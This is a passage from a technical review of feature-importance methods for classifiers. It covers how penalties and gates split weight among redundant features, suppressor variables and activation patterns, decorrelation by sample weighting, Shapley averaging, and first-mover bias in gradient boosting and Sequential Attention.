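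The L1 penalty, in the second row, is the same for every split in which the signs agree, so a tiny difference between the copies can determine which one gets the weight. If the values of one copy are 1% smaller, that copy needs a coefficient 1% larger to have the same effect, so the penalty is lowest when all the weight is on the other copy. A squared penalty would still split the weight almost evenly. With an L1 penalty, random noise in two near-copies can also shift the weight onto one of them.

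The third row is equivalent to ordinary weight decay when each feature passes through two successive gates. It favours a single copy, but which one depends on the initial parameter values.

With one gate per feature and equal weight decay on both factors, the effective penalty is the L1 penalty, so the starting point decides here too. Take a balanced start, with each importance weight $s_j$ equal to its network weight. Under gradient flow, the importance weight of each copy follows

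$$\frac{ds_j}{dt}=-s_j\,\bigl(L'(b)+\lambda\bigr),$$

where $b$ is the sum of the two coefficients. The bracket is the same for both copies, so their importance weights always grow or shrink by the same factor and keep their original ratio. Suppose they start at 0.1 and 0.2, there is no weight decay, and the best total coefficient is 2. The coefficients end at 0.4 and 1.6, and the importance weights at 0.63 and 1.26. A reader would call one copy twice as important as the other, purely because of how training began.

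Without a gate, gradient flow preserves the difference between the coefficients instead of their ratio, so the same starting values of 0.01 and 0.04 end at 0.985 and 1.015. With the gate, that negligible initial difference becomes a large one. Optimisers such as Adam, which take steps of similar size for both copies, would end nearer to an even split.

But splitting weight evenly among copies can also rank a strong feature below a weak one. Suppose a data set contains ten copies of a feature with a d-prime of 2 and one independent feature with a d-prime of 0.5, all with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The best total coefficient is 2 for the copies and 0.5 for the weak feature. If the copies share their total evenly, each gets 0.2 and ranks below the weak feature. After a balanced start, the importance weights are 0.45 for each copy and 0.71 for the weak feature. With five copies,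 each would get a coefficient of 0.4 and still rank below the weak feature.

The average of these eleven weights is 0.47, so keeping only the features with above-average weights, as Li and Sun did with their six inputs, would remove all ten copies and keep the weak feature. The AUC would drop from 0.928 to 0.638. Removing any one copy would not lower the AUC, so each copy's low weight reflects how little it adds to the other nine, but not how much the ten contribute together.

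### Measurements of sharing and instability

A redundant feature can even outrank the features that affect the outcome. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of two features plus noise, and three other features have no effect on it. The first two features have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.8. Fröhlich and colleagues trained random forests, which average many decision trees, and scored each feature by how much the splits on it reduced the prediction error. On average over 1,000 simulated data sets, the three features with no effect scored highest.

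The covariances explain why. All the features have a variance of 1, so each true feature has a covariance of $1+0.5=1.5$ with the outcome, while each of the others has $0.8+0.8=1.6$. The redundant features are better predictors when used alone. When all the correlations were 0.8, the covariances became 1.8 for the true features and 1.6 for the others, and the true features scored highest again. The score was therefore a reasonable measure of marginal importance, but misleading for anyone who wanted to know which features affect the outcome.

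Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often feature selection fails as correlation rises. Their own method does not train a network to select features. For Gaussian features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it averages

$$y\left(\Sigma^{-1}xx^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}-\Sigma^{-1}\right)$$

over the cases, where $x$ is the vector of features and $y$ the outcome. In a large sample, the rows and columns of this matrix are zero for features that the true function does not use. The method keeps the features with large entries in the matrix's leading eigenvectors.

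In the simulations, neighbouring features have a correlation of $\rho$, features two places apart have $\rho^2$, and so on. With 2,000 cases and 3,000 features, the method found every true feature for $\rho$ up to 0.2, but only 93% at 0.5 and 79% at 0.6. The rate of false selections at 0.6 works out to about one per data set, so the method selected a wrong feature in place of roughly one of the five true ones. Features with these moderate correlations are still far from exact copies.

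Du and colleagues also compared their method with LassoNet and another neural selection method at values of $\rho$ from 0 to 0.5. The version of their method that first screens out unpromising features did better in nearly all settings. The exception was an outcome built from squared combinations of the features, for which LassoNet was almost perfect at every value of $\rho$. They used a default network design for the two competing methods, so tuning might narrow the gap. The comparison also tests which features a method selects and provides little evidence about how it ranks them.

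Neither of these studies shows how much the credit given to each feature changes when the same network is retrained on the same data. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues tested this in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (2025), using artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each map has 460 ocean grid cells, whose correlations are based on real observations. The outcome is a sum of 460 functions, one for each cell, so the true contribution of every cell is known. They made nine versions of the data with increasing correlation by repeatedly blending the correlation matrix with one in which every correlation is 1. For each version and each of four sample sizes, from 1,000 to 1 million maps, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

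They then estimated each cell's contribution to a prediction in two ways. One multiplies the cell's value by the slope of the network's output with respect to that cell. In a linear model this product is $b_jx_j$. It includes both the importance weight and the network weight, so it avoids the scale problem. The other, SHAP, estimates the average change in the prediction from adding the cell to different sets of other cells.

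Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between the estimated and true contributions. With 1,000 maps, the average rose at first, perhaps because smoother maps made the task easier. But the spread widened sharply in the more correlated versions, where some estimates were much worse than any in the less correlated versions. With 1 million maps, the networks recovered the true contributions almost perfectly at every level of correlation. Correlated features that are not exact copies differ in some cases, and a large enough sample contains many such cases.

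The spread could have come from the networks or from the methods that explain them. To find out which, Krell and colleagues changed the values of cells and checked whether the predictions moved as the estimated contributions implied. Correlation hardly affected the results. They concluded that the networks had learned different functions that predicted about equally well, and that the estimates described each function reasonably accurately. The study did not include importance weights from a gate, but those weights also belong to one trained function, so they would also differ between networks that predict about equally well.

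The ten networks tended to match the truth on the maps where they agreed with each other. Krell and colleagues suggest training several networks when the truth is unknown and treating disagreement among them as a warning sign. Disagreement is good evidence of a problem, but agreement does less to rule one out. For example, with a squared penalty, every run would give the ten copies in the earlier example the same low weights. Averaging the weights over many runs would not help either, since it would tend to produce the same even split.

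### Scoring groups of features

If the data determine the total weight of similar features better than how it is divided among them, one can score the features as a group. Krell and colleagues scored square blocks of neighbouring cells. Using two-by-two blocks instead of single cells substantially improved the agreement with the true contributions, and the improvement tended to be larger for more correlated versions of the data. Most of the disagreement had come from networks using different cells in the same small neighbourhood. Summing the SHAP values of single cells worked as well as applying SHAP to whole blocks, so the grouping required no extra runs.

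Adding up the importance weights of duplicated features is misleading, because the sum depends on how the copies split the coefficient. After a balanced start, if ten copies evenly share a total coefficient of 2, their importance weights sum to 4.47. If one copy has the whole coefficient, the sum is 1.41. The squared weights sum to 2 in both cases, since each squared weight equals the size of a coefficient. Summing the squares fails for softmax gates, for unbalanced starts, and when the coefficients have opposite signs, as in the two-feature example at $r=0.8$. It is safer to score the group's combined contribution to the output, which for a linear classifier is the sum of $s_jw_jx_j$ over the group.

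Grouping genetic variants by gene can reveal agreement between selection methods that comparing individual variants misses. Du and colleagues looked for variants associated with cognitive test scores in 755 participants in an Alzheimer's study. Their method and LassoNet each selected 24 of 377 variants, but only two variants were on both lists. The methods also selected different variants in the same gene, *PSD3*. Variants that lie close together are often correlated because people tend to inherit them together, so the two *PSD3* variants may carry much the same information.

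Scoring features as a group gives a less specific answer, since the score does not show which member matters. Someone also has to choose the groups. Correlation is a matter of degree, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary, and distant parts of the ocean can be correlated too. Krell and colleagues recall that in their earlier work on a network that forecasts fog, different groupings could lead to opposite descriptions of what the network did.

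*Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called ExCIR and a group version called BlockCIR. BlockCIR finds the weighted average of a group's features that correlates best with the model's output, and computes the ExCIR score of that average. On simulated vehicle-sensor data, the highest-scoring single feature, braking, scored 0.127, while the group of control inputs scored 0.428.

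The published formula does not support reading these numbers as importance. With some algebra, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{(\bar x-\bar y)^2}{(\bar x-\bar y)^2+2(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2)},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means of the feature and the output, and $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are their variances. Nothing in it depends on whether the feature and the output vary together. Shuffling the outputs among the cases would leave every single-feature score unchanged, and a feature identical to the output would score zero. Averaging several features usually lowers the variance, which can raise a group's score even if the group has nothing to do with the output.

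Sengupta and colleagues report a favourable test of ExCIR on EEG recordings from people with and without dementia. A classifier retrained on the six features with the highest ExCIR scores was right 62.7% of the time, against 56.2% for the top six by SHAP. If their software uses the published formula, though, the higher accuracy cannot come from measuring how the features relate to the output.

### Removing correlation during training

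Another remedy changes the data that the model learns from. Fröhlich and colleagues call theirs local sample weighting, or losaw. It takes one target feature at a time and gives each case the weight

$$\frac{P(x_p)}{P(x_p\mid x_{-p})},$$

where $x_p$ is the case's value of the target feature and $x_{-p}$ stands for its values of all the other features. Cases in which the target has an unusual value, given the other features, count for more. In the weighted data, the target is independent of the other features.

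In one of their examples, two features agree in 80% of cases, each is 0 or 1 equally often, and the outcome always equals the first feature. The average outcome is 0.8 when the second feature is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0, so the second feature looks important. To remove the correlation between the features, losaw gives each agreeing case a weight of $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and each disagreeing case a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$. All four combinations are then equally common in the weighted data. The average outcome is now 0.5 whatever the value of the second feature, so that feature no longer looks important.

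Unequal weights make the data less informative. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. In this example, 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of about 640. Stronger correlation can make the loss far greater. For two Gaussian features, the variance of the ideal weights is infinite once the correlation reaches 0.5, so a few cases can dominate. Losaw therefore caps the largest weights to keep the effective sample size above a chosen fraction of the original. A lower fraction removes more of the correlation but leaves less data to learn from.

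Fröhlich and colleagues built the weighting into random forests, computing new weights for each candidate feature at every split. One test repeats the earlier problem with 100 features. The outcome depends on two features with a correlation of 0.4, and a third feature has a correlation of 0.8 with both. They measured how well the scores separated the two true features from the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. With 5,000 cases, ordinary forests reached 0.417, which is the value when the third feature ranks first and the true ones second and third.

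With losaw, the value rose to 0.656 for Gaussian features and 0.999 for three-valued features. The share of variance that the forests explained in new data also rose slightly, from 0.885 to 0.888 for the Gaussian features and from 0.898 to 0.902 for the three-valued ones. With only 500 cases, however, losaw brought no improvement for the three-valued features.

For neural networks, the weighting happens in each training step. The program measures how strongly the current output responds to each feature, picks one feature at random with probability proportional to that response, and draws a batch of cases using the weights that decorrelate that feature. Fröhlich and colleagues tested this on a convolutional network with 1,000 features, seven of which affected the outcome. They scored each feature by the average size of the output's slope with respect to it. The last two columns show the gap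 between the lowest score among those seven features and the highest score among the rest, with all scores rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | Variance explained, ordinary training | Variance explained, losaw | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, losaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the features | 0.451 | 0.439 | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Sum of thresholds | 0.452 | 0.441 | 0.293 | 0.313 |
| Products of thresholds | 0.355 | 0.366 | 0.009 | 0.064 |

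The gap widened in all three cases, with a loss of about one percentage point of explained variance in the first two. But ordinary training had already ranked the features almost perfectly, so this test left little room for improvement. The evidence for losaw is much stronger in forests than in networks, and none of it comes from a trained gate.

Losaw is also designed to give no credit to a feature that the true function does not use, however well that feature separates the classes on its own. In the two-feature example at $r=0.5$, the second feature should score zero despite its AUC of 0.760. This scoring suits someone who wants to know what drives an outcome, but not a researcher looking for any measurable sign of a disease.

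The method cannot distinguish between exact copies of a feature, because weighting can decorrelate them only if they differ in some cases.

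## Features with no separating power that still receive weight

A well-trained classifier may give some of its largest importance weights to suppressors, which are features that cannot separate the classes on their own. In contrast, copies of a strong feature can have low weights even though each copy separates the classes well.

The simplest example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor records a brain signal $z$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance:

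$$x_1 = z+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

Suppose $z$ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, $x_2$ is a disturbance unrelated to the class, and $x_1=z+x_2$. On its own, $x_2$ does no better than guessing. But $x_1-x_2=z$, so a classifier with coefficients 1 and −1 is always right. Because these coefficients have equal magnitude, a gate would give the two features the same importance weight after a balanced start.

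The same thing can happen with measurements over time. To detect the brain's response to a stimulus, a classifier may subtract the activity recorded just before the stimulus. That earlier interval then gets a large weight, although it contains no response.

### How large the weight can get

Real disturbances rarely cancel perfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a version with Gaussian noise ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). The class means are 1 and −1 on $x_1$ and 0 on $x_2$. Within each class, the features have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $r$. The coefficients of the best classifier then have the ratio

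$$\frac{b_2}{b_1}=-\frac{r\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}.$$

Within a class, a case that is one unit higher on $x_2$ is on average $r\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ units higher on $x_1$. The classifier subtracts this predictable part of the noise from $x_1$, so the coefficient on $x_2$ is $-r\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ times the coefficient on $x_1$. With $\sigma_1^2=0.8$, $\sigma_2^2=0.5$ and $r=0.8$, this factor is −1.01, so $x_2$ has a slightly larger coefficient in absolute value even though it has no separating power.

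The ratio depends on the units of the two features, as coefficients always do, but not on how far apart the classes are. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the suppressor's coefficient is twice that of the informative feature. Both coefficients are positive in that example because the correlation is negative, so a minus sign does not reliably identify a suppressor.

Standardising the features helps when there is only one of each kind. The ratio becomes $-r\sigma_1/\sqrt{1+\sigma_1^2}$, which is always smaller than 1 in size and is −0.53 in the first Gaussian example. But one suppressor can serve many features at once. Suppose four sensors each record $z+d$ plus some independent noise of their own, and a fifth records only $d$. The best classifier computes

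$$x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4-4x_5.$$

If $z$ and $d$ each have variance 1 and the independent noise has variance 0.25, the standardised coefficients are 1.5 for each informative sensor and −4 for the fifth sensor, the suppressor, which now ranks first by magnitude.

### Why sparsity penalties do not remove suppressors

An L1 penalty removes irrelevant features because they barely lower the loss, but a suppressor can lower it a great deal.

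The first example shows how long a suppressor can survive. Let the disturbance have a variance of 1, and fit the labels 1 and −1 with a squared loss and an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$. The quantity to minimise is

$$(1-b_1)^2+(b_1+b_2)^2+\lambda\left(|b_1|+|b_2|\right).$$

For $\lambda$ below 2/3, the solution is $b_1=1-\lambda$ and $b_2=-(1-1.5\lambda)$. A penalty of 0.2 gives coefficients of 0.8 and −0.7. The suppressor's coefficient reaches zero only when $\lambda$ reaches 2/3, at which point the penalty has shrunk the informative feature's coefficient to a third of its unpenalized value.

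The same calculation applies to a gate with equal weight decay on both factors, because this is equivalent to an L1 penalty. At $\lambda=0.2$, the importance weights are 0.89 for the informative feature and 0.84 for the suppressor. Any feature that a sparse model keeps may therefore be a suppressor, although there are fewer features to investigate, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper.

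### Correcting the weights with the feature covariance

In their 2013 paper, Haufe and colleagues distinguish backward models, which compute the signal from the features as a classifier does, from forward models, which describe how the signal shows up in each feature. A backward model's coefficients serve to extract the signal, partly by cancelling noise, so a feature that contains no signal can have a large coefficient and one that does contain it can have a small coefficient.

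For a linear classifier with one output, they obtain the forward model by multiplying the coefficients by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features:

$$a=\Sigma b,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad a_j=\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,\;b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots).$$

They call $a$ the activation pattern. (The full formula also divides by the variance of the output, which does not affect the ranking.) Each entry measures how strongly a feature varies with the classifier's output. In the first example, with a disturbance of variance 1,

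$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The suppressor scores exactly zero, because the output equals $z$ and $x_2$ is unrelated to $z$. It also scores zero in the Gaussian version, whatever the correlation.

The correction also changes the scores of redundant features. Li and Sun's noisy copy $x_{10}$ has a coefficient of zero when $x_1$ is also in the model, but its pattern entry is 0.7 times that of $x_1$. Exact copies receive equal pattern entries, however training divided the weight among them. In the earlier example with ten copies and one weak feature, each copy's pattern entry is four times that of the weak feature, which matches the ratio of their d-primes, 2 and 0.5.

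The corrected scores therefore reflect marginal separating power, whereas the raw coefficients are closer to conditional separating power. With ordinary least squares, each corrected score is the covariance between that feature and the label, which can be calculated without training a classifier.

For a gated classifier, the correction must use the whole coefficient, $s_jw_j$, because the importance weights lack the sign. Multiplying the same covariance matrix by importance weights of 1 and 1 gives 3 and 2, so the suppressor would still look important. The results also depend on each feature's units, but dividing them by the features' standard deviations fixes this.

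The method also assumes that the classifier is linear and that its output estimates the signal well, so the pattern of a poorly fitted classifier can be wrong. It detects only linear relationships. Li and Sun's $x_3$, whose background lies on both sides of the signal, has no covariance with the class and would score zero despite its separating power.

Other methods that account for correlations between features can also pass this test. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues found three more that give the suppressor exactly zero importance in their Gaussian example. One of them, the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), measures how much the average output changes with a feature's value. Raw coefficients, the usual forms of SHAP and several other popular methods all gave the suppressor some importance.

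### Tests on simulated images and brain recordings

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested many of these methods on images of 8 by 8 pixels. They generated each image as

$$x=\lambda_1\,a\,y+\lambda_2\,d\,\rho+\lambda_3\,\eta,$$

where $y$ is the class, 1 or −1, and $a$ is a fixed signal pattern with one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern $d$ has blobs in the upper left and upper right, and its strength $\rho$ varies at random from image to image. The last term is correlated noise that affects every pixel. Because the two patterns overlap in the upper left, a classifier can use the upper right corner to clean up the signal there, although that corner contains no information about the class.

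The experiment used 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, with logistic regression and a single-layer network trained without regularisation. At the highest strength, $\lambda_1=0.08$, both classifiers were almost always right. Each importance method was evaluated by AUC, which here is the probability that the method scores a random pixel containing signal above a random pixel without signal.

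At the highest strength, the activation pattern, FIRM, and two methods that extend the pattern to neural networks, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, came close to a perfect AUC of 1. The raw weights scored lower and gave substantial importance to the upper right corner even when classification was nearly perfect. When Wilming and colleagues scored the network methods image by image, the raw weights ranked just behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution, ahead of the other network methods.

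Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs around one case, both levelled off at an AUC of about 0.6. In a harder version, Wilming and colleagues removed the lower left blob, so the distractor covered the entire signal. The methods vulnerable to suppressors then made many more mistakes among their highest-scoring pixels.

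The activation pattern's success is unsurprising, because the benchmark defines an important pixel as one with a statistical relationship to the class, and the pattern estimates almost exactly that. The other methods' poor performance at measuring marginal importance is more informative. The distractor was very strong, making up 46% of the mixture even at the highest signal strength, so the benchmark does not show how often suppressors cause problems in real data.

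Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, found less of this problem in a more realistic setting. They took recordings from 38 electrodes inside the skull of a resting epilepsy patient and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in half of the trials. They varied the number of these electrodes and the strength of the signal, then trained two kinds of linear classifier, an ordinary support vector machine and one that used as few electrodes as possible.

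Electrodes without a signal rarely reached the top ten by weight, especially when the signal was strong or present in many electrodes. Testing each electrode separately, an alternative to using weights, also produced false positives when the signal was strong. According to the study, weights can sometimes be trusted, but it is hard to know whether a particular data set is one of those cases.

The Gaussian formula, in which the distance between the classes does not matter, describes the best possible classifier. A support vector machine instead looks for the widest gap between the classes in the training data. If the signal already creates a wide gap, cancelling noise adds little. This may explain why strong signals gave more accurate weights, an effect that seems to conflict with the formula. The study used background recordings from only one patient and did not vary how the noise was correlated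 between electrodes, which determines a suppressor's weight.

### Extending the correction to non-linear models

A non-linear network has no single set of coefficients to correct. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, therefore apply the correction around one case at a time. Their method, PatternLocal, first uses LIME or a similar method to approximate the network near the case with a linear model. It then calculates how each feature varies with the output $\tilde y$ of that linear model across the training data, counting nearby cases more heavily:

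$$a_j=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{near}}(x_j,\tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{near}}(\tilde y)+\lambda}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate when few training cases are nearby.

The paper illustrates the method with three features, $x_1=u_1+d$, $x_2=u_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, where $u_1$, $u_2$ and $d$ are independent. The class depends on whether $u_1$ and $u_2$ have the same sign, so $x_3$ is a suppressor. The best classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, and its slope with respect to each feature differs from case to case. The table shows the scores for a case with $u_1=-1$ and $u_2=1$, when $u_1$, $u_2$ and $d$ each have a variance of 1. Each row is scaled so that $x_1$ scores 1.

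| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the classifier | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Corrected, all training cases count equally | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Corrected, Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Gjølbye and colleagues prove that the suppressor scores zero, and it scored almost zero in their simulation. But the proof uses the covariances of the whole data set, as in the second row. If the method uses only nearby cases, the features are less correlated among them, so the correction is weaker. In an extremely small neighbourhood the correction disappears, and the method returns the original slopes. Users must therefore choose between describing the network near one case and fully removing suppressors.

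The main test used images from *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark in which small block shapes determine the class and smoothed background noise creates suppressors. PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and smoothed noise, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on images where they knew the right answer, which is impossible in most applications.

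PatternLocal's results were weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. It scored 0.166 and LIME scored 0.171 on a measure of distance from the true lesions (lower is better), but integrated gradients, a method based on the network's slopes, scored 0.101. PatternLocal did best only when the comparison was limited to the image regions that each method scored above 0.9.

### Whether a suppressor is important

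Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue that a feature should never count as important if it has no statistical relationship with the class. Their example works like the earlier one of age and blood pressure, but with sex as the suppressor. A doctor who sees a high importance score for sex might wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease. Haufe and colleagues gave an example in 2013 where a mistake would be even more serious, in which a surgeon uses classifier weights to decide which brain tissue is safe to remove.

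The opposing argument is that the model uses the suppressor and performs worse without it. The Gaussian example with $\sigma_1^2=0.8$, $\sigma_2^2=0.5$ and $r=0.8$ has the following error rates.

| Classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Trained on both features | 3.1% |
| Trained on $x_1$ only | 13.2% |
| Trained on $x_2$ only | 50% |
| Trained on both, with the values of $x_2$ then shuffled | 19.1% |

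Losing $x_2$ more than quadruples the error rate, so an importance score of zero would mislead an engineer deciding which sensors to keep. Shuffling $x_2$ exaggerates the loss, though, because the classifier still subtracts $x_2$, which now adds noise instead of cancelling it. The error rate ends up higher than if the classifier had never had the feature.

Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" such a feature. In the first example, the output $x_1-x_2$ is statistically independent of $x_2$. A stronger heartbeat raises both features equally and leaves the output unchanged, but altering only the recorded value of $x_2$ does change the output. Whether the model uses $x_2$ therefore depends on which of these changes one means.

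This ambiguity matters when the feature is a protected attribute, such as sex or race. Suppose a test score equals ability plus a gap between two groups that is unrelated to ability. A hiring model that subtracts the gap gives group membership a large weight, which makes its output independent of the group. Removing group membership because of its large weight would make the output depend on the group again.

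Both sides are right, but about different notions of importance. A suppressor has no marginal importance because it does not separate the classes on its own, but it has conditional importance because a model loses accuracy without it. A large weight on a suppressor is therefore an error for the surgeon, who needs to know where the signal is, but correct for someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain activity, who needs every feature that improves accuracy.

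Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evidence, for example by keeping only features that are both important to the model and related to the class. A feature with a large coefficient but no relationship with the class may be a suppressor, while one with a clear relationship but almost no coefficient is probably redundant. In practice, related and unrelated features are harder to distinguish, because few real features are completely unrelated to the class and even a trivial relationship can be detected in a large enough data set.

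## What parallel, joint and sequential architectures measure

A joint architecture trains on all the features together. A parallel architecture fits each feature to the labels separately, and a sequential architecture fits each feature to what the earlier features left unexplained. The three designs measure different things, so they can score the same feature differently even when training works perfectly. Li and Sun built their particle physics classifier in both a parallel and a sequential version.

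The two Gaussian features from the earlier example have d-primes of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 within each class. Their squared d-primes are 4 and 1, but their joint squared d-prime is only 4 because the second feature is redundant. Squared d-prime is convenient here because the gains from adding features one at a time sum to the total.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
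| Parallel: each feature alone | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sequential, feature 1 first | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sequential, feature 2 first | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Joint: what each adds to the other | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Parallel scores measure each feature's marginal separating power, so they stay the same whatever other features the data set contains. Their sum of 5 exceeds the true total because it counts the shared information twice. This double counting hurts a classifier that adds up the separate fits. The log-odds fitted to each feature alone have slopes of 2 and 1, and a classifier that adds them has an AUC of 0.909, lower than the 0.921 that feature 1 reaches by itself.

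A joint network also reaches the total of 4, but training it produces coefficients, here 2 and 0, rather than shares of that total. The last row of the table gives the nearest equivalent in squared d-prime.

In the sequential rows, feature 2 scores either 1 or 0, and both values are correct. A sequential score depends on both the feature and its place in the order, so it means little without a list of the features that came before.

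A feature can gain more by coming second than by coming first. With a correlation of 0.8, feature 1 gains 4 and feature 2 gains 1 in either order. With a correlation of 0.9, feature 1 gains 4 if it comes first and 6.37 if it comes second, while feature 2 gains 1 or 3.37. Each feature gains more in second place because it can then cancel noise in the other. The difference is larger for the Gaussian suppressor in the earlier table of error rates, which gains nothing if it comes first and 8.89 if it follows the informative feature. The informative feature has a squared d-prime of 5 on its own.

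### Averaging over orders

*Shapley Decomposition of R-Squared in Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls the dependence on order a "first come first serve system". The usual remedy is to average each feature's gain over all possible orders. In the example, feature 1 gets $(4+3)/2=3.5$ and feature 2 gets $(0+1)/2=0.5$, which add up to 4. For $p$ features, the average gain of feature $i$ is

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),$$

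where $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in the set, and $v(S)$ measures how well a model with those features performs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

*Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) traces the method to a 1980 proposal for linear regression by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Researchers in several fields later reinvented it under other names. It is the same calculation as the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

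The result depends on the performance measure. For models with a yes-or-no outcome, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend the proportion by which the features reduce cross-entropy, relative to a model with no features. If the two classes are equally common and the model captures the true probabilities, this proportion equals the mutual information in bits, which is 0.49 for feature 1 and 0.16 for feature 2. Feature 1 then gets about five sixths of the total, compared with seven eighths when the measure is squared d-prime.

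Averaging requires a model for every subset of the features, which means 1,024 models for ten features and about $10^{253}$ for the 840 inputs of the EEG decoder. *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) describes a way to reduce the computation by averaging over a moderate number of random orders. Each order still requires one model per feature, unless orders share subsets. Learned importance weights don't require these extra models.

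Averaging also gives credit to a redundant feature when a joint fit would not. Feature 2 receives 0.5 although its coefficient is zero. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) notes that the shares become equal as features approach perfect correlation. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) objects that with $d$ perfect copies, each gets only $1/d$ of the credit, which is close to zero when $d$ is large. It also questions why a feature's importance should depend on all the smaller models that leave out other features.

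The dilution is milder than for coefficients, though. In the earlier example with ten copies of a strong feature and one weak feature, each copy gets $4/10=0.4$ and the weak feature gets 0.25, so the ranking is correct. With 17 copies, each would get 0.235 and rank below the weak feature. Averaging also gives suppressors credit. The Gaussian suppressor gets 4.44 of a total of 13.89.

### When training determines the order

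Many sequential methods determine the order of the features during training. Gradient boosting, for example, builds a series of decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous trees. If two features are nearly identical, tiny differences in the data or the random seed can decide which one the first tree uses.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, simulated five features with equal true importance and a correlation of 0.9. They measured the share of the group's SHAP importance that went to the top feature. In a single boosted model, this share grew as they added trees. It stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over several independently trained models and averaged the scores.

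Averaging also made the rankings more reproducible. The paper's measure of agreement between repeated runs was 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees and about 0.977 for an average over independent models. The difference was much larger on a set of breast cancer measurements, where agreement was 0.376 with the usual practice of explaining the single best model and 0.925 with averaging.

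Their explanation is that the first feature keeps an advantage in fitting the remaining errors. This explanation is less certain than the measurements. If each step made a small linear update instead of adding a tree, fitting one feature would reduce that feature's covariance with the errors more than its near-copy's. The next update would favour the near-copy, and the importance would end up split between the two.

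In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that averaging has an unavoidable drawback when features are interchangeable. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking must change from one model to the other, contradict one of them, or declare a tie. Averages over many models tend towards the tie, which is reasonable for two copies of the same feature but does not help anyone who wants a strict ranking.

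### Sequential Attention

Sequential Attention, the method that Yasuda and colleagues developed, uses a softmax gate to choose the order. To select $k$ features, it repeats these steps $k$ times:

1. Pass every feature selected so far to the network unchanged, with a multiplier of 1.
2. Multiply each remaining feature by its softmax weight.
3. Train the gate and the network together.
4. Select the remaining feature with the largest weight.

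Sequential Attention is a substitute for greedy forward selection that takes less computation. Greedy selection trains a separate model for every candidate feature in every round, so choosing 50 of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit would require training 37,975 models. Sequential Attention needs 50, and in practice Yasuda and colleagues train only one, dividing its training into 50 phases and resetting the gate after each.

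Fu and Axiotis (2026), in the Google Research article *Sequential Attention*, describe the recalculated weights as reflecting how much each feature adds to those already selected. Redundant features should get low weights because the network already has full access to the selected ones.

However, softmax weights can't be compared across rounds, because they sum to 1 over the remaining features in every round. If the first round selects feature 1 in the two-feature example, feature 2 is the only candidate left, so its weight is 1 even though it adds nothing to feature 1. The useful information is therefore the order in which features are selected, not the size of their weights.

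**The link to Orthogonal Matching Pursuit.** Yasuda and colleagues prove what the winner measures in their simplified, linear version of the method. This version replaces the softmax with free weights and adds a squared penalty on both the gate weights and the coefficients of the unselected features. By Hoff's result, this penalty amounts to an L1 penalty on their combined coefficients.

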